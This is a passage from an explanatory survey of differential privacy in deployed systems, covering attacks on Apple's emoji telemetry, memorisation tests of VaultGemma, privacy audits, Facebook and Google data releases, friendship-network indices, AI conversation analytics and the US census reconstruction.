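In Apple's method, the device turns an emoji into a row of 1,024 bits with a single 1, then flips each bit with a probability of 12%, or only 1.8% for websites. Several emojis can share the same row, so one report never identifies an emoji with certainty. But if someone nearly always chooses emojis with the same skin tone, more of their reports will match that tone than would be expected by chance.

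Gadotti and colleagues simulated 150,000 users for each test. The users differed in how often they chose emojis that come in several skin tones and in how consistently they chose one tone. The attacker received one report a day from each user and tried to infer which of six tones the user preferred. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. When the attacker knew roughly how popular each emoji was in the general population, it was right for 29% of users after a week and 64% after six months. Without that knowledge, it was right for 31% after six months. A company that collects such reports would have this knowledge, since the system is designed to measure popularity.

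The attack also accurately estimated how likely each guess was to be right, so an attacker could concentrate on the most exposed users. After three months, the attack made no mistakes on the 5% of users for whom this estimated likelihood was highest.

In a second test, the attacker tried to infer which of five political groups of news websites a user visited most. When these sites accounted for 20% of a user's visits and 83% of those news visits went to one group, the attack identified the right group 91% of the time after 90 reports. When only a third of a user's news visits went to the preferred group, it was right 40% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

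The table compares the attack with one on the users' actual choices, with no noise added. The percentages are averages over every possible level of caution, from guessing for all users to guessing only for those the attacker is most confident about. The attacker knows how popular each emoji or website is.

| Daily reports | Skin tone, with noise | Skin tone, without noise | News preference, with noise | News preference, without noise |
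|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37% | 86% | 74% | 87% |
| 30 | 61% | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| 90 | 80% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 180 | 88% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The noise gave some protection to skin tone preferences for months, but after 30 reports it hardly protected news preferences.

Gadotti and colleagues also tested the emoji attack on real behaviour, using emojis from public tweets and adding noise with Apple's method. The attack was right for more than half of the people who had used any emoji that comes in several skin tones. After 180 reports, it was right for 82.5% of the fifth of users it was most confident about. Its most confident guesses were less accurate than in the simulation because few people used such emojis both often and consistently.

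Nobody carried out this attack on Apple's own data. Apple says it discards user identifiers and IP addresses when the reports arrive, which would prevent an attacker from linking a user's reports. Gadotti and colleagues accept that this would limit the attack to a single report, but they object that users have to trust Apple to do it, when the local model is meant to make such trust unnecessary. They add that if users did trust Apple to unlink their data, the noise would be mostly unnecessary. Their results also do not show what share of Apple's users are exposed, because they simulated users with a wide range of habits without knowing how common each habit is.

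McSherry's reply to the Gowalla attack would not apply here, because the leak comes from the user's own reports, and a user who switched off reporting would reveal nothing. The definition of differential privacy already implies this risk, since the user-level guarantee weakens with every report. Apple could reduce the leak by lowering ε or limiting the number of reports, but its statistics would become less accurate. It could also send the reports through an intermediary that shuffles them, so that Apple cannot tell which ones belong together. Users would then have to trust the intermediary not to cooperate with Apple.

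### Repeated text in VaultGemma

Repetition causes a similar problem in language models such as VaultGemma, whose guarantee of ε ≤ 2 covers a single sequence. To check for memorisation, Google took about a million samples from the training data, spread evenly across its sources. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and compared the model's continuation with the next 50 tokens. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma*, the model reproduced none of the samples, even when Google counted continuations with up to 10% of the text different. The earlier Gemma models, which were trained without differential privacy, all reproduced some text in this test.

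Finding no memorisation in a million samples is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in a million. VaultGemma's training data would fill nearly 13 billion sequences, so if the samples were representative, the model could still have memorised passages from tens of thousands of those sequences. Random samples are also unlikely to include many of the most frequently repeated passages, which models memorise most easily.

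The formal guarantee is weaker for such passages too. For a document that Google's training mixture included seven times, the maximum, the group guarantee of ε = 14 allows the probability of an output to rise by a factor of about 1.2 million, and the slack δ grows from about 1 in 9 billion to about 1 in 50,000. The same passage, such as a software licence or a much-quoted paragraph, can also appear in different documents. With 13 or more copies, δ is so large that group privacy sets no limit. Google acknowledged part of this in its *VaultGemma* blog post, saying that the model can generally provide information that appears in many sequences.

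In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi deliberately tested passages that were likely to have been repeated. They started with 15,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Each was 100 tokens long and appeared there at least five times. In the Pile, the same text always followed the first half of the passage, and the second half did not simply repeat itself or copy the first. Converting the passages to VaultGemma's tokens left 14,460.

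VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly for 7.6% of the passages, or about 1,100. The table compares it with three models trained without differential privacy. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, and Llama 3.2 1B is a Meta model.

| Model | Exact match | Less than 10% different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
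| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

When Diwan and colleagues allowed five attempts, exact matches rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. When they asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma's rate fell to 4.3%. They conclude that private training reduced memorisation by about 30% but did not eliminate it.

This does not contradict Google's result or the guarantee. Google measured how often VaultGemma reproduces a typical piece of its training data, while Diwan and colleagues chose passages that a model was especially likely to have memorized. They state that the guarantee does not cover such passages.

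In one of their examples, VaultGemma received the first half of a hash, a long string of random-looking digits and letters that identifies a file, and correctly produced the second half. A model that had never seen the hash would have practically no chance of doing this. Even if seven training sequences contained the hash, group privacy would limit the chance to about 1 in 50,000. So if the privacy guarantee holds, the hash probably appeared in more than seven sequences.

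The 30% figure is less certain than the finding that some memorisation occurs. Diwan and colleagues did not have VaultGemma's training data, so they counted repetitions in the Pile. Some of the passages may have appeared hundreds of times in Google's data and others never. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text in general, which could lower its score even on passages that a good model can complete without memorising them.

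In a second test, they gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. In two cases, the answer contained details that matched a real person. They do not present this as evidence of memorisation, because they could not check whether the details were in the training data.

A company that trains on its users' messages will normally have repeated data, because people type their address, signature and relatives' names again and again. A user-level guarantee would cover one person's repetitions, but it would give weaker protection to an address that five relatives all type.

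### What privacy audits can check

A privacy audit uses an attack to test the claimed ε. The auditor runs the training algorithm many times, half of them with an invented record added to the data, and uses the attack to guess which runs included the record. Suppose the auditor guesses that the record is present in 300 of the 1,000 runs that include it and in 10 of the 1,000 that do not. The first rate is 30 times the second, which suggests an ε of at least ln 30, or about 3.4. Even allowing for chance, ε is almost certainly above 2.6. If the developer claimed ε = 2, there must be a mistake in the proof or the software.

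Audits are useful because such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. A program that fails to cap some of the gradients may still produce a normal-looking model. Audits can also show when a proven guarantee is close to the actual leakage. Humphries and colleagues cite experiments by Milad Nasr and others in which an attacker who knew all the other records could reach the theoretical limit. If an audit finds much less leakage than the proof allows, the proof may be loose or the attack may be weak, and the audit alone does not show which.

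Training a large model thousands of times would take far too much compute, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) cites work on what an auditor can and cannot establish from a single training run. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a software library that gives developers ready-made auditing tools. Google used parts of this library to train VaultGemma.

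A standard audit changes one unit at a time because differential privacy is defined for such changes. If an auditor added and removed only Mary's record at the health office, the results would agree with the claimed ε of 0.5, even though the published count can reveal with near certainty that she is ill. Similarly, an audit that inserted an invented sequence once into VaultGemma's training data could confirm ε ≤ 2 without detecting any of the memorisation that Diwan and colleagues found. They recommend that developers test both random passages and those most at risk. An auditor could also insert the same sequence different numbers of times and record how many copies it takes for the model to begin reproducing it.

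Related people are harder to include in an audit than repeated text. Jayawardana and colleagues point out that a recent statistical audit of local methods did not examine leakage caused by correlation. The data holder may also lack the records needed for the test. A hospital with data only on its own patients can compare members only with other patients of the same hospital. Humphries and colleagues warn that a tool such as ML Privacy Meter, which tests a model with membership inference attacks, might then underestimate the risk. The model would produce similar outputs for members and non-members from that hospital, although an outsider might easily distinguish both from patients elsewhere.

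An audit that covered Mary's relatives would need to compare releases computed from everyone's data, from everyone's except Mary's, and from everyone's except her whole family's. It would also need to measure what an attacker could infer without any release, which the Gowalla experiment did not measure. The auditor would have to decide in advance which people to treat as related. If Mary had caught the disease from a colleague instead, removing her family's records would not show how much an attacker could learn about her from the colleague's record.

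## Social and behavioural data released or collected by platforms

Audits and proofs test a guarantee one unit at a time, so the protection people get depends heavily on what the data holder has chosen as the unit. To keep the noise low, platforms have mostly chosen units smaller than a person, such as a click, a trip or a day of use.

### Facebook's data on shared links

In April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to give academics data for studying how social media affect elections. The political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily set up Social Science One to run the project. They expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty. King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they thought grouping the data by link, vetting researchers and auditing their analyses would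 protect users well enough. Facebook, which had to pay a $5 billion fine after the scandal, took a stricter view of privacy law. Both sides eventually accepted differential privacy, which King and Persily call "a technological solution to a political problem".

The dataset released in February 2020 covered 38 million web addresses that people had shared publicly on Facebook more than about 100 times. For each link, it gave how many users had viewed, clicked, liked or shared it, and how many had shared it without clicking. It broke these counts down by month, country, age and gender, and in the United States also by estimated political leaning.

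Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) explain how Facebook protected the counts in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*. Four of the five were paid advisers to Facebook and the fifth had worked there, though the advisers kept editorial control. The unit of privacy is a single action, such as Alice clicking on a particular link. Facebook added Gaussian noise to every count and chose the amount so that 99% of users would have a strong guarantee covering all their actions.

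With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss for a user with k actions grows roughly with √k. Facebook therefore estimated, for each type of action, the number of actions that 99% of users did not exceed, and set the noise for a user with that many. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by a privacy researcher who blogs as Ted, lists the resulting ε as 0.41 for each type of action, with δ = 0.00001. For all types together, 96.6% of users have an ε of at most 1.69.

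If the limit for views were 10,000 links, for example, the noise in each view count would need a standard deviation of about 980. Someone who had viewed a million links would have an ε of roughly 5 for their views alone. The most active users, who may matter most in a study of misinformation, therefore get the weakest protection.

The 99% rule also makes one person's guarantee depend on how active other people are. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out that adding inactive users would weaken everyone's protection, because it would lower the limit that 99% of users stay below, and Facebook would then add less noise.

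Ted's figures leave out the privacy loss from estimating these limits and from choosing which links to include. To choose the links, Facebook added Laplace noise with a scale of 5 to the number of public shares, which implies ε = 0.2 for one share. Facebook added no noise to the web addresses, because users had already posted them publicly. Some of these addresses contain personal details, so Facebook removed common patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers.

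The privacy guarantee is narrower than Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* stated, particularly for very active users. The FAQ told researchers that the noise would prevent any attack from revealing anything about what users had shared. Kifer and colleagues describe per-action protection as a principled compromise and urge organisations that adopt it to keep working towards a user-level guarantee.

### How the noise affected research

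Facebook published the noisy counts unchanged, including negative ones. Although a negative number of clicks is impossible, changing negative counts to zero would push averages upwards, and researchers can make such changes themselves.

The noise matters much more for a single link than for a news outlet. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (2022) notes that each link needs rows even for months and countries in which nobody interacted with it. With 31 months, seven age categories and three gender categories, one link has 651 rows for a single country. If the noise in each row had a standard deviation of 40 clicks, the noise in their total would have a standard deviation of about 1,020 clicks. The error would be 51% for a link with 2,000 clicks, but 0.5% for the total of 10,000 such links from one outlet.

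This agrees with researchers' experience. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) found the noise low enough to estimate reliably how popular news sources were. But many researchers wanted the data because it covered individual links. The University of Maryland's *Cracking the Privacy Code* reports that a major complaint among them was that nobody understood the noise's effects well.

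Ratios, such as clicks per view, need particular care because noise can bring the denominator close to zero. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), which used the data to study ideological segregation, relied on ratios only where the denominator was large compared with its noise, and calculated worst-case ranges for the ratios.

Noise can mislead a researcher even in a very large dataset. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that it can make a relationship look weaker or stronger than it is, or reverse its direction. Suppose a researcher uses clicks and shares to predict how often users report a link as false, with all three measured in standard deviations. Clicks and shares have a correlation of 0.8, and the true effect of one extra standard deviation is to raise reports by 1 for clicks and lower them by 0.5 for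 shares.

If noise doubles the variance of the click counts, an ordinary regression gives about 0.26 for clicks and +0.09 for shares. The estimate for shares has the wrong sign because shares are correlated with clicks and pick up part of the effect that the noise hides. More data would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting the estimates.

Evans and King correct this by adapting methods that statisticians use for measurement error. The researcher subtracts the variance of the noise (1 in this example) from the variance of the observed clicks (2), then solves the usual regression equations. With enough data, this recovers the true effects of 1 and −0.5. Researchers usually have to estimate the variance of measurement error, but here they know it exactly because publishing it does not weaken differential privacy.

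The corrected estimates are less certain than estimates from the original data would be. King and Persily compare this loss of certainty to having a large sample instead of the whole population. Evans and King released free software for the correction. Facebook produced its own version, according to the page for their paper, *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*.

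The correction deals only with the noise, not with the bias from restricting the data to widely shared links. That restriction can make news, and false news in particular, appear up to four times as common as it is on Facebook as a whole.

In September 2021, it emerged that Facebook had left about half of its US users out of the data, which were supposed to cover all users. The missing users were those whose political leanings Facebook could not estimate. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the figures did not match a report that Facebook had published on widely viewed content. The error was unrelated to differential privacy, so correcting for the noise could not have fixed it. Researchers had no access to the raw data and had to trust that Facebook had counted correctly before adding the noise.

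### Google's mobility reports

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google published daily figures on how much people's movements had changed in countries, regions and areas such as US counties. The figures were meant to help health officials see the effect of measures such as stay-at-home orders. The data came from users who had switched on Location History, which is off by default.

*Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes a process in which the unit of privacy is everything one user contributes in one day. For each area, Google counted the users who visited places such as parks or grocery shops. It limited each user to four combinations of place type and area per day at each of the three geographic levels. In the US, 99% of users had no more than three such combinations at county level, so the limit removed little data.

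The table shows how the privacy loss adds up for one user on one day.

| Statistic | Country | Region | County | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to public places | 4 × 0.11 | 4 × 0.11 | 4 × 0.22 | 1.76 |
| Time at home | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Presence at work | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| All | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 2.64 |

To calculate the average time at home, Google added noise to the total hours and to the number of users, then divided the first by the second. The noise in the total typically changes the average by about 11 seconds in a county with 50,000 users and by about 19 minutes in one with 500.

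Google compared each day with the same day of the week in January and early February 2020 and published only the percentage change. It withheld a figure if there was a 5% or greater chance that noise had changed it by more than 10 percentage points. If visits to a county's parks had not changed, and the uncertainty was the same for the earlier period as for the day itself, the county would need roughly 350 park visitors a day for Google to publish the figure. The published figures were therefore accurate, but small places often had gaps.

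A daily unit does much less to protect a routine. Over 250 working days, the upper bound on one user's privacy loss adds up to ε = 660, though the actual leakage can be much smaller. Suppose Google had published the noisy counts themselves, and an attacker who knew everyone else's movements wanted to find out whether Mary went to work every day. On any single day, the noise in the county's count would almost completely hide her. But averaging 250 daily counts would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 6.4 to 0.4, letting the attacker guess correctly about 89% of the time. Google published percentages instead of counts, and no real attacker knows everyone else's movements, so this attack would be much harder in practice.

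### The dispute over Google's weekly trips

Researchers had argued about the same problem in an earlier Google dataset. In 2019, Aleix Bassolas and colleagues, some of them at Google, used data from 300 million Google Maps users to study the structure of cities. The data gave weekly counts of people who had travelled from one area to another. Google added Laplace noise at ε = 0.66 and removed counts below 100. The paper stated that the data would improve an attacker's certainty that somebody was in the dataset by at most about 16% over a random guess.

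Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, objected that the 16% figure applied only to someone who made a single trip. At ε = 0.66, an attacker's belief can rise from 50% to 66%, a gain of 16 percentage points. But each additional trip changes another count and gives the attacker more evidence.

They simulated the attack on a different dataset, based on mobile phone records. The attacker knew everyone else's trips and all of the target's, and had to work out whether the published counts included the target. When the target had made three different trips in a week, the attacker was right 70.5% of the time. One of the three researchers had made 32 different trips in a typical week, which would have let an attacker identify his presence with 95.4% certainty. For someone who made 70 trips, the privacy loss could reach ε = 46.2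 in a week and about 2,402 in a year.

In their reply, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) agreed that the 16% figure did not apply to the whole dataset. They accepted that they should have said more clearly that the unit of privacy was whether someone had travelled from one particular area to another in a given week. They added that the areas were squares of about 1.3 square kilometres, so several trips between exact addresses might count as one. They also said it was unrealistic to assume an attacker who knows everyone else's movements, and maintained that the data were anonymous for all practical purposes.

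Neither side disputes the mathematics. The attack shows what the formal guarantee fails to rule out, not what an ordinary outsider could do with the data. But the 2019 paper had used the same all-knowing attacker to reassure readers, so it was fair for Houssiau and colleagues to test the paper's claim against that attacker. The review *Anonymization* describes the more general risk that, with location data, a guarantee for single events might still let someone infer a person's home address from repeated visits.

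### Social capital data from Facebook friendships

In 2022, the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues used Facebook data to publish statistics on friendships in US counties, postcodes, schools and universities. The best known is *economic connectedness*, the average share of friends with high socioeconomic status among people with low socioeconomic status. Of the measures they studied, it was the strongest predictor of whether children from poor families in an area went on to earn more as adults. Many other researchers have since used the published statistics.

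Chetty and colleagues added noise with a privacy parameter of ε = 8, but without a formal privacy guarantee. In *Differential Privacy for Network Connectedness Indices*, Rutter, Liu and Rahimian (2026) explain that the guarantee is missing because Chetty's team based the noise on the largest effect one person could have on the index in the actual data. This effect is usually far smaller than the largest effect in any possible network, so the index needs much less noise. But the largest observed effect is itself private information, because one unusual person may determine it.

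A simplified example shows how this can break the guarantee. Suppose that nobody can change their school's index by more than 0.1, so at ε = 8 the noise has a scale of 0.0125. A pupil who could change the index by 0.5 then joins one of the schools, and the scale for every school rises to 0.0625. Someone who knows the true index of a different school sees that its published figure is off by 0.2. An error of that size is about 72,000 times as likely with the pupil in the data as without, but differential privacy at ε = 8 allows a factor of at most about 3,000.

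Rutter and colleagues do not report any such attack on the data, and a realistic attacker would probably learn much less. But there is no proven limit on what an attacker could learn. A similar dataset for the United Kingdom, published in 2025, also has added noise but no formal guarantee.

### Why node privacy would drown the index

Chetty and colleagues did not simply base the noise on the worst case, because removing one person can change the index from 1 to 0. This happens in a network where one high-status person is friends with everyone else, and the others all have low status and no other friends. Every low-status person then has only high-status friends, so the index is 1. If the high-status person leaves, nobody has any friends, and the index is 0 by convention.

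One person can therefore move the index across its whole range, from 0 to 1, however large the network is. Under node privacy, which protects a person together with all their ties, the noise must have a scale of 1/ε. Its standard deviation would be 1.41 at ε = 1, and still 0.18 at ε = 8.

Protecting only single ties and attributes does not by itself solve the problem. If the person in the centre stays but their recorded status changes from high to low, the index also falls from 1 to 0. Someone may have friends in thousands of areas, so changing their status could affect thousands of published figures. Rutter and colleagues also reject capping the number of friends, because richer and poorer people can differ in how many they have and a low cap could distort the index.

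### Randomising attributes first

Rutter and colleagues instead add noise in two stages, one for people's attributes and one for their ties. They define neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one tie and one person's attribute. The guarantee does not hide whether someone is in the network or which area they belong to.

In the first stage, the data holder applies randomised response to everyone's attribute and changes it to the opposite with probability

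p = 1/(1 + e^(ε_a)),

where ε_a is the part of the budget used for attributes. This makes groups look more mixed than they are. As with the two-coin survey, the data holder can correct for this, here by subtracting p from each person's observed share of high-status friends and dividing the result by 1 − 2p.

The data holder also no longer knows for certain who belongs to the low-status group, so it gives each person a weight of (1 − p)/(1 − 2p) if their randomised attribute is "low" and −p/(1 − 2p) if it is "high". On average, these weights are 1 for people who are really low-status and 0 for everyone else, so their sum, B, estimates the size of the low-status group. To estimate the index, the data holder multiplies each person's weight by their corrected share, adds up the results and divides by B, or by 1 if B is less than 1.

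The second stage protects ties. Adding or removing a tie affects the shares of only two people, so the data holder can use Laplace noise with a scale of

2(1 − p)/((1 − 2p)² · ε_t · B),

where ε_t is the part of the budget for ties. The total guarantee is ε_a + ε_t. The noise shrinks as the low-status group grows, and the star-shaped network no longer causes a problem, because the first stage has already protected the attribute of the person in the centre.

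Suppose a network has two low-status people, Ann and Ben, and two high-status people, Carl and Dina. Ann is friends with all three others, and Ben is friends with Ann and Dina. Two thirds of Ann's friends and half of Ben's have high status, so the true index is the average of these fractions, 0.583.

With ε = 8 split equally, p is about 1.8%, and there is a 93% chance that nobody's attribute changes.

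| Person | Observed share of high-status friends | Corrected share | Weight | Weight × corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.667 | 0.673 | 1.019 | 0.685 |
| Ben | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.019 | 0.509 |
| Carl | 0 | −0.019 | −0.019 | 0.0003 |
| Dina | 0 | −0.019 | −0.019 | 0.0003 |
| Sum | | | 2.000 | 1.195 |

Dividing 1.195 by 2 gives 0.598, close to the true value. But the noise for ties has a scale of 0.26, so the published figure is useless for such a small group. If randomised response had also changed Dina's status to "low", the estimate before this noise was added would have been only 0.10.

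Both problems become smaller in larger networks. With 100 low-status people, the noise for ties has a scale of about 0.005. The randomised attributes then cause most of the remaining error, which also shrinks as the network grows. The data holder needs to randomise the attributes only once and can then reuse them for any number of areas without further privacy loss. A tie can affect the figures for at most two areas.

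### The test on 46 villages

Rutter and colleagues tested the method on survey data from villages in Karnataka, in southern India. For households from historically disadvantaged groups, mostly defined by caste, they measured the average share of ties outside those groups. They left out four villages that each had six or fewer such households, too few for stable estimates. The remaining 46 villages had 99 to 354 households each.

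Over 1,000 runs per village at ε = 8, the method's noise had an average standard deviation of 0.03, while the true index varied between villages with a standard deviation of 0.12. The private figures therefore mostly reflected real differences between villages. They were more accurate for larger villages, and accuracy began to decline as ε fell towards 4.

A privacy budget of ε = 8 is high for a village survey. Half of it (ε = 4) protects a household's group, so an attacker's belief about the group could rise from 50% to 98.2%. In practice, the attacker would learn much less, because Rutter and colleagues advise against publishing the randomised attributes themselves. The other half protects a single tie. For a household with 20 ties, group privacy gives ε = 84 for its group and all its ties together. The villages are also strongly divided by caste, so anyone who knows a household's friends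 may be able to guess its group without the index.

The method also worked well at ε = 8 on data from 168,000 users of the streaming service Twitch, with users ranked instead of divided into two groups. Rutter and colleagues developed the ranking version for forthcoming statistics on friendships between richer and poorer Facebook users in many countries. It would give such statistics a formal guarantee that the 2022 release lacks, at the same nominal ε as that release.

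### Telemetry from browsers and phones

Facebook and Google held the raw data in all of these releases, but Google and Apple have also collected data in the local model. Google introduced RAPPOR in its Chrome browser in 2014 to collect information such as users' home page settings, which can reveal unwanted software. The browser turned each answer into a row of bits and randomly changed some of them. It stored and reused this noisy row so that Google could not remove the noise by averaging repeated reports of the same answer. Before sending each report, the browser added more noise so that the stored row would not serve as an identifier.

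Reusing the noise does not help if the answers to two different questions reveal the same fact. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, found an example in Chrome's code for Android phones. When a website offered to install an app, Chrome reported the site, then reported it again if the user dismissed the offer. A user can dismiss an offer only after it appears, so both reports revealed the same visit. If each report has its own noise, the privacy loss for the visit doubles. Google has since retired RAPPOR.

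Apple has used the local model since the mid-2010s to learn which emojis are popular, which new words people type, and which websites drain the battery or crash the browser. The privacy budget renews every day, which allows the attack on repeated emoji reports described earlier.

Other platforms also renew their privacy budgets. The table shows 30-day totals of the values Ted lists for someone who contributes as much as possible in every period.

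| Data | Unit of privacy | ε per unit | Total ε over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, new words | one user's day | 16 | 480 |
| Microsoft, time spent in Windows apps | one user's six hours | 1.67 | 201 |
| Apple, emojis | one user's day | 4 | 120 |
| Google mobility reports | one user's day | 2.64 | 79 |
| Facebook's pandemic movement maps | one user's day | 2 | 60 |
| Google searches for symptoms | one user's day | 1.68 | 50 |
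| LinkedIn, engagement with posts | one user's month, per analyst | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| Wikipedia page views since 2023 | one user's day | 0.72 | 22 |

The totals come from simple addition, so they are upper limits, and a total of 79 does not mean an attacker can learn nearly four times as much as with 22. The comparison also leaves out that anyone can download the Wikipedia statistics, whereas Apple's reports go only to Apple. Ted notes that Apple also removes identifiers and shuffles the reports, which would probably give a better guarantee against anyone who sees only the resulting statistics.

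LinkedIn is unusual in setting a monthly privacy limit for each analyst. Every query uses ε = 0.15 of that limit, and an analyst who reaches it can run no more queries that month. Repeating a query on the same day gives exactly the same answer, which prevents the analyst from averaging out the noise. Two analysts who share their answers can still learn more than either could alone.

In April 2025, Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to improve its AI features. For Genmoji, which creates new emojis from a description, Apple polls the devices of users who have agreed to share analytics to find out whether a particular phrase has appeared on them. Each device sometimes sends a random answer, and Apple says hundreds of people have to use a phrase before the company can discover it.

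For features such as email summaries, Apple needs longer examples but does not want to collect real emails. It generates artificial messages and sends participating devices a numerical representation of each. Each device compares these with a few of its user's recent emails, then sends back a noisy report of which artificial message is the closest match. Apple can then test or train its models on the types of message reported most often. A report reveals much less than an email would, but it still depends on what the user has written. Apple's announcement explained the method but gave no value for ε, so users cannot tell how strong the guarantee is or how quickly it weakens with repeated reports.

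### Conversations with AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants want to know what people use them for, but the conversations can contain medical questions, legal problems or company secrets. Summarising free text is much harder than counting clicks, because a summary may repeat a detail from a single conversation.

Anthropic described its solution, Clio, in December 2024. A language model first summarises each conversation and is told to leave out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few different users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

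These steps make it unlikely that a rare personal detail will reach an analyst, but they do not satisfy differential privacy, because one more conversation can push a group over the minimum size and make its description appear. A model may fail to remove a name, and there is no proven limit on how often that happens. Removing details before grouping is still useful because it can protect even a secret that appears in many conversations.

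In 2025, researchers at Google proposed Urania, a system with a formal differential privacy guarantee for individual conversations. It groups the conversations using a differentially private method, then makes a noisy count of the keywords in each group. A language model describes each group using only its most common keywords. By the post-processing rule, nothing the model writes can weaken the guarantee.

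The researchers compared Urania with a system they had modelled on Clio. Stronger privacy settings produced fewer and less detailed topics. In one comparison, however, a language model acting as judge preferred the private descriptions up to 70% of the time. This does not show that they were more informative, because descriptions based on common keywords may have been broader and easier to match to a group.

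They also tried to detect whether a sensitive conversation had been in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.58 against the Clio-like system, which has no privacy guarantee, and 0.53 against Urania. The difference is small because grouping already hid most of the information this attack relied on. A different attack might find more in the Clio-like system, but Urania's guarantee would still limit what any attack could learn from one conversation.

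Urania's stated ε applies to each conversation, so under group privacy, someone who discusses the same illness in 50 conversations is guaranteed only the weaker protection of 50ε. If hundreds of employees ask an assistant about their company's unannounced layoffs, Urania may report the topic, because its noise hides only rare topics.

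## Differential privacy in the US census

The US Census Bureau has much less choice than Facebook or Google about what to publish. It counts the whole population every ten years, and the results determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. Governments also use them to draw electoral districts and distribute public money. For redistricting, the Bureau publishes figures for areas as small as a census block, which is often a single city block and may have only one resident. Federal law also forbids it to publish anything that identifies the data a particular person supplied. The Bureau used differential privacy in the 2020 census to try to meet both obligations.

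### Rebuilding the 2010 records

According to Desfontaines's blog post *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, from 1990 to 2010 the Census Bureau protected census data mainly by swapping. It exchanged the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere, so nobody could be sure that an unusual record in a table belonged to the person it seemed to describe. In 2010, swapping left each block's total population and number of adults unchanged.

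John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and colleagues at the Bureau later attacked the 2010 tables, as they describe in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, and the reconstruction theorem implies that so many accurate statistics can reveal the records behind them.

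The researchers used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. One table might show that a block has a single Asian man aged 30 to 34. Another might list the Asian men in the surrounding neighbourhood by exact age. If the only one in that age range is 33, the man in the block must be 33. A computer program combined a huge number of these clues to find a list of residents that matched the totals in the tables, with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each person.

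In a 2021 court declaration, Abowd reported that 46% of the rebuilt records exactly matched a confidential record. Allowing an error of one year in age raised this to 71%. The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers searched commercial databases for people of the same sex and age in the same block, and found names for 138 million records. When they checked these against the confidential files, 52 million were right, or 17% of the population. With a better list of names and addresses, an attacker could have correctly identified up to 179 million people.

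An outsider could not have made that last check, and 62% of the names from the commercial databases were wrong. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper raised a more basic objection in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), comparing the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. A large block has residents of most ages, so an invented 34-year-old woman will often match somebody by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper filled blocks with invented people of random age and sex, and assigned everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity. They estimated that about 41% of these people would match a real resident, close to the Bureau's 46%.

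This is a strong objection to the 46% figure, but guessing the most common race is always wrong for people of any other race. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at these people separately. They found that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that every record was correct. In those blocks, 3.4 million people differed from the most common race and ethnicity, and the attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

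The two results concern different kinds of inference. Someone who guesses that Mary is white because nearly everyone in her block is white is relying on her neighbours' records, and under the causal reading differential privacy would not prevent this. The tables revealed the race of the 3.4 million people because they included those people's own answers, and differential privacy limits this kind of leak.

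### The 2020 system

The Bureau built a system called TopDown for the 2020 census. It works with six levels of geography: the nation, states, counties, tracts of about 4,000 people, block groups and blocks. At each level, the Bureau counts people by race, ethnicity, whether they are of voting age and what kind of residence they live in. It then adds a random whole number, positive or negative, to each count. Each state's total population stays exact, so the noise cannot affect how many House seats the state receives. The number of homes in each block also stays exact.

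Some of the noisy counts are negative, and the counts for the blocks in a county do not add up to the county's own noisy count. The Bureau therefore adjusts the counts before publishing them, starting at the national level. It finds the table of non-negative whole numbers that best fits the noisy national counts. It then does the same for the states, requiring their tables to sum to the national table, and continues down to the blocks. Under the post-processing rule, the adjustment does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

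Measuring every level separately keeps the figures for large areas accurate. If the Bureau added noise only to blocks, with a standard deviation of 3 people, the total for a county with 5,000 blocks would have an error of about 210 people. If it adds noise directly to the county count, the error can be as low as 2 people.

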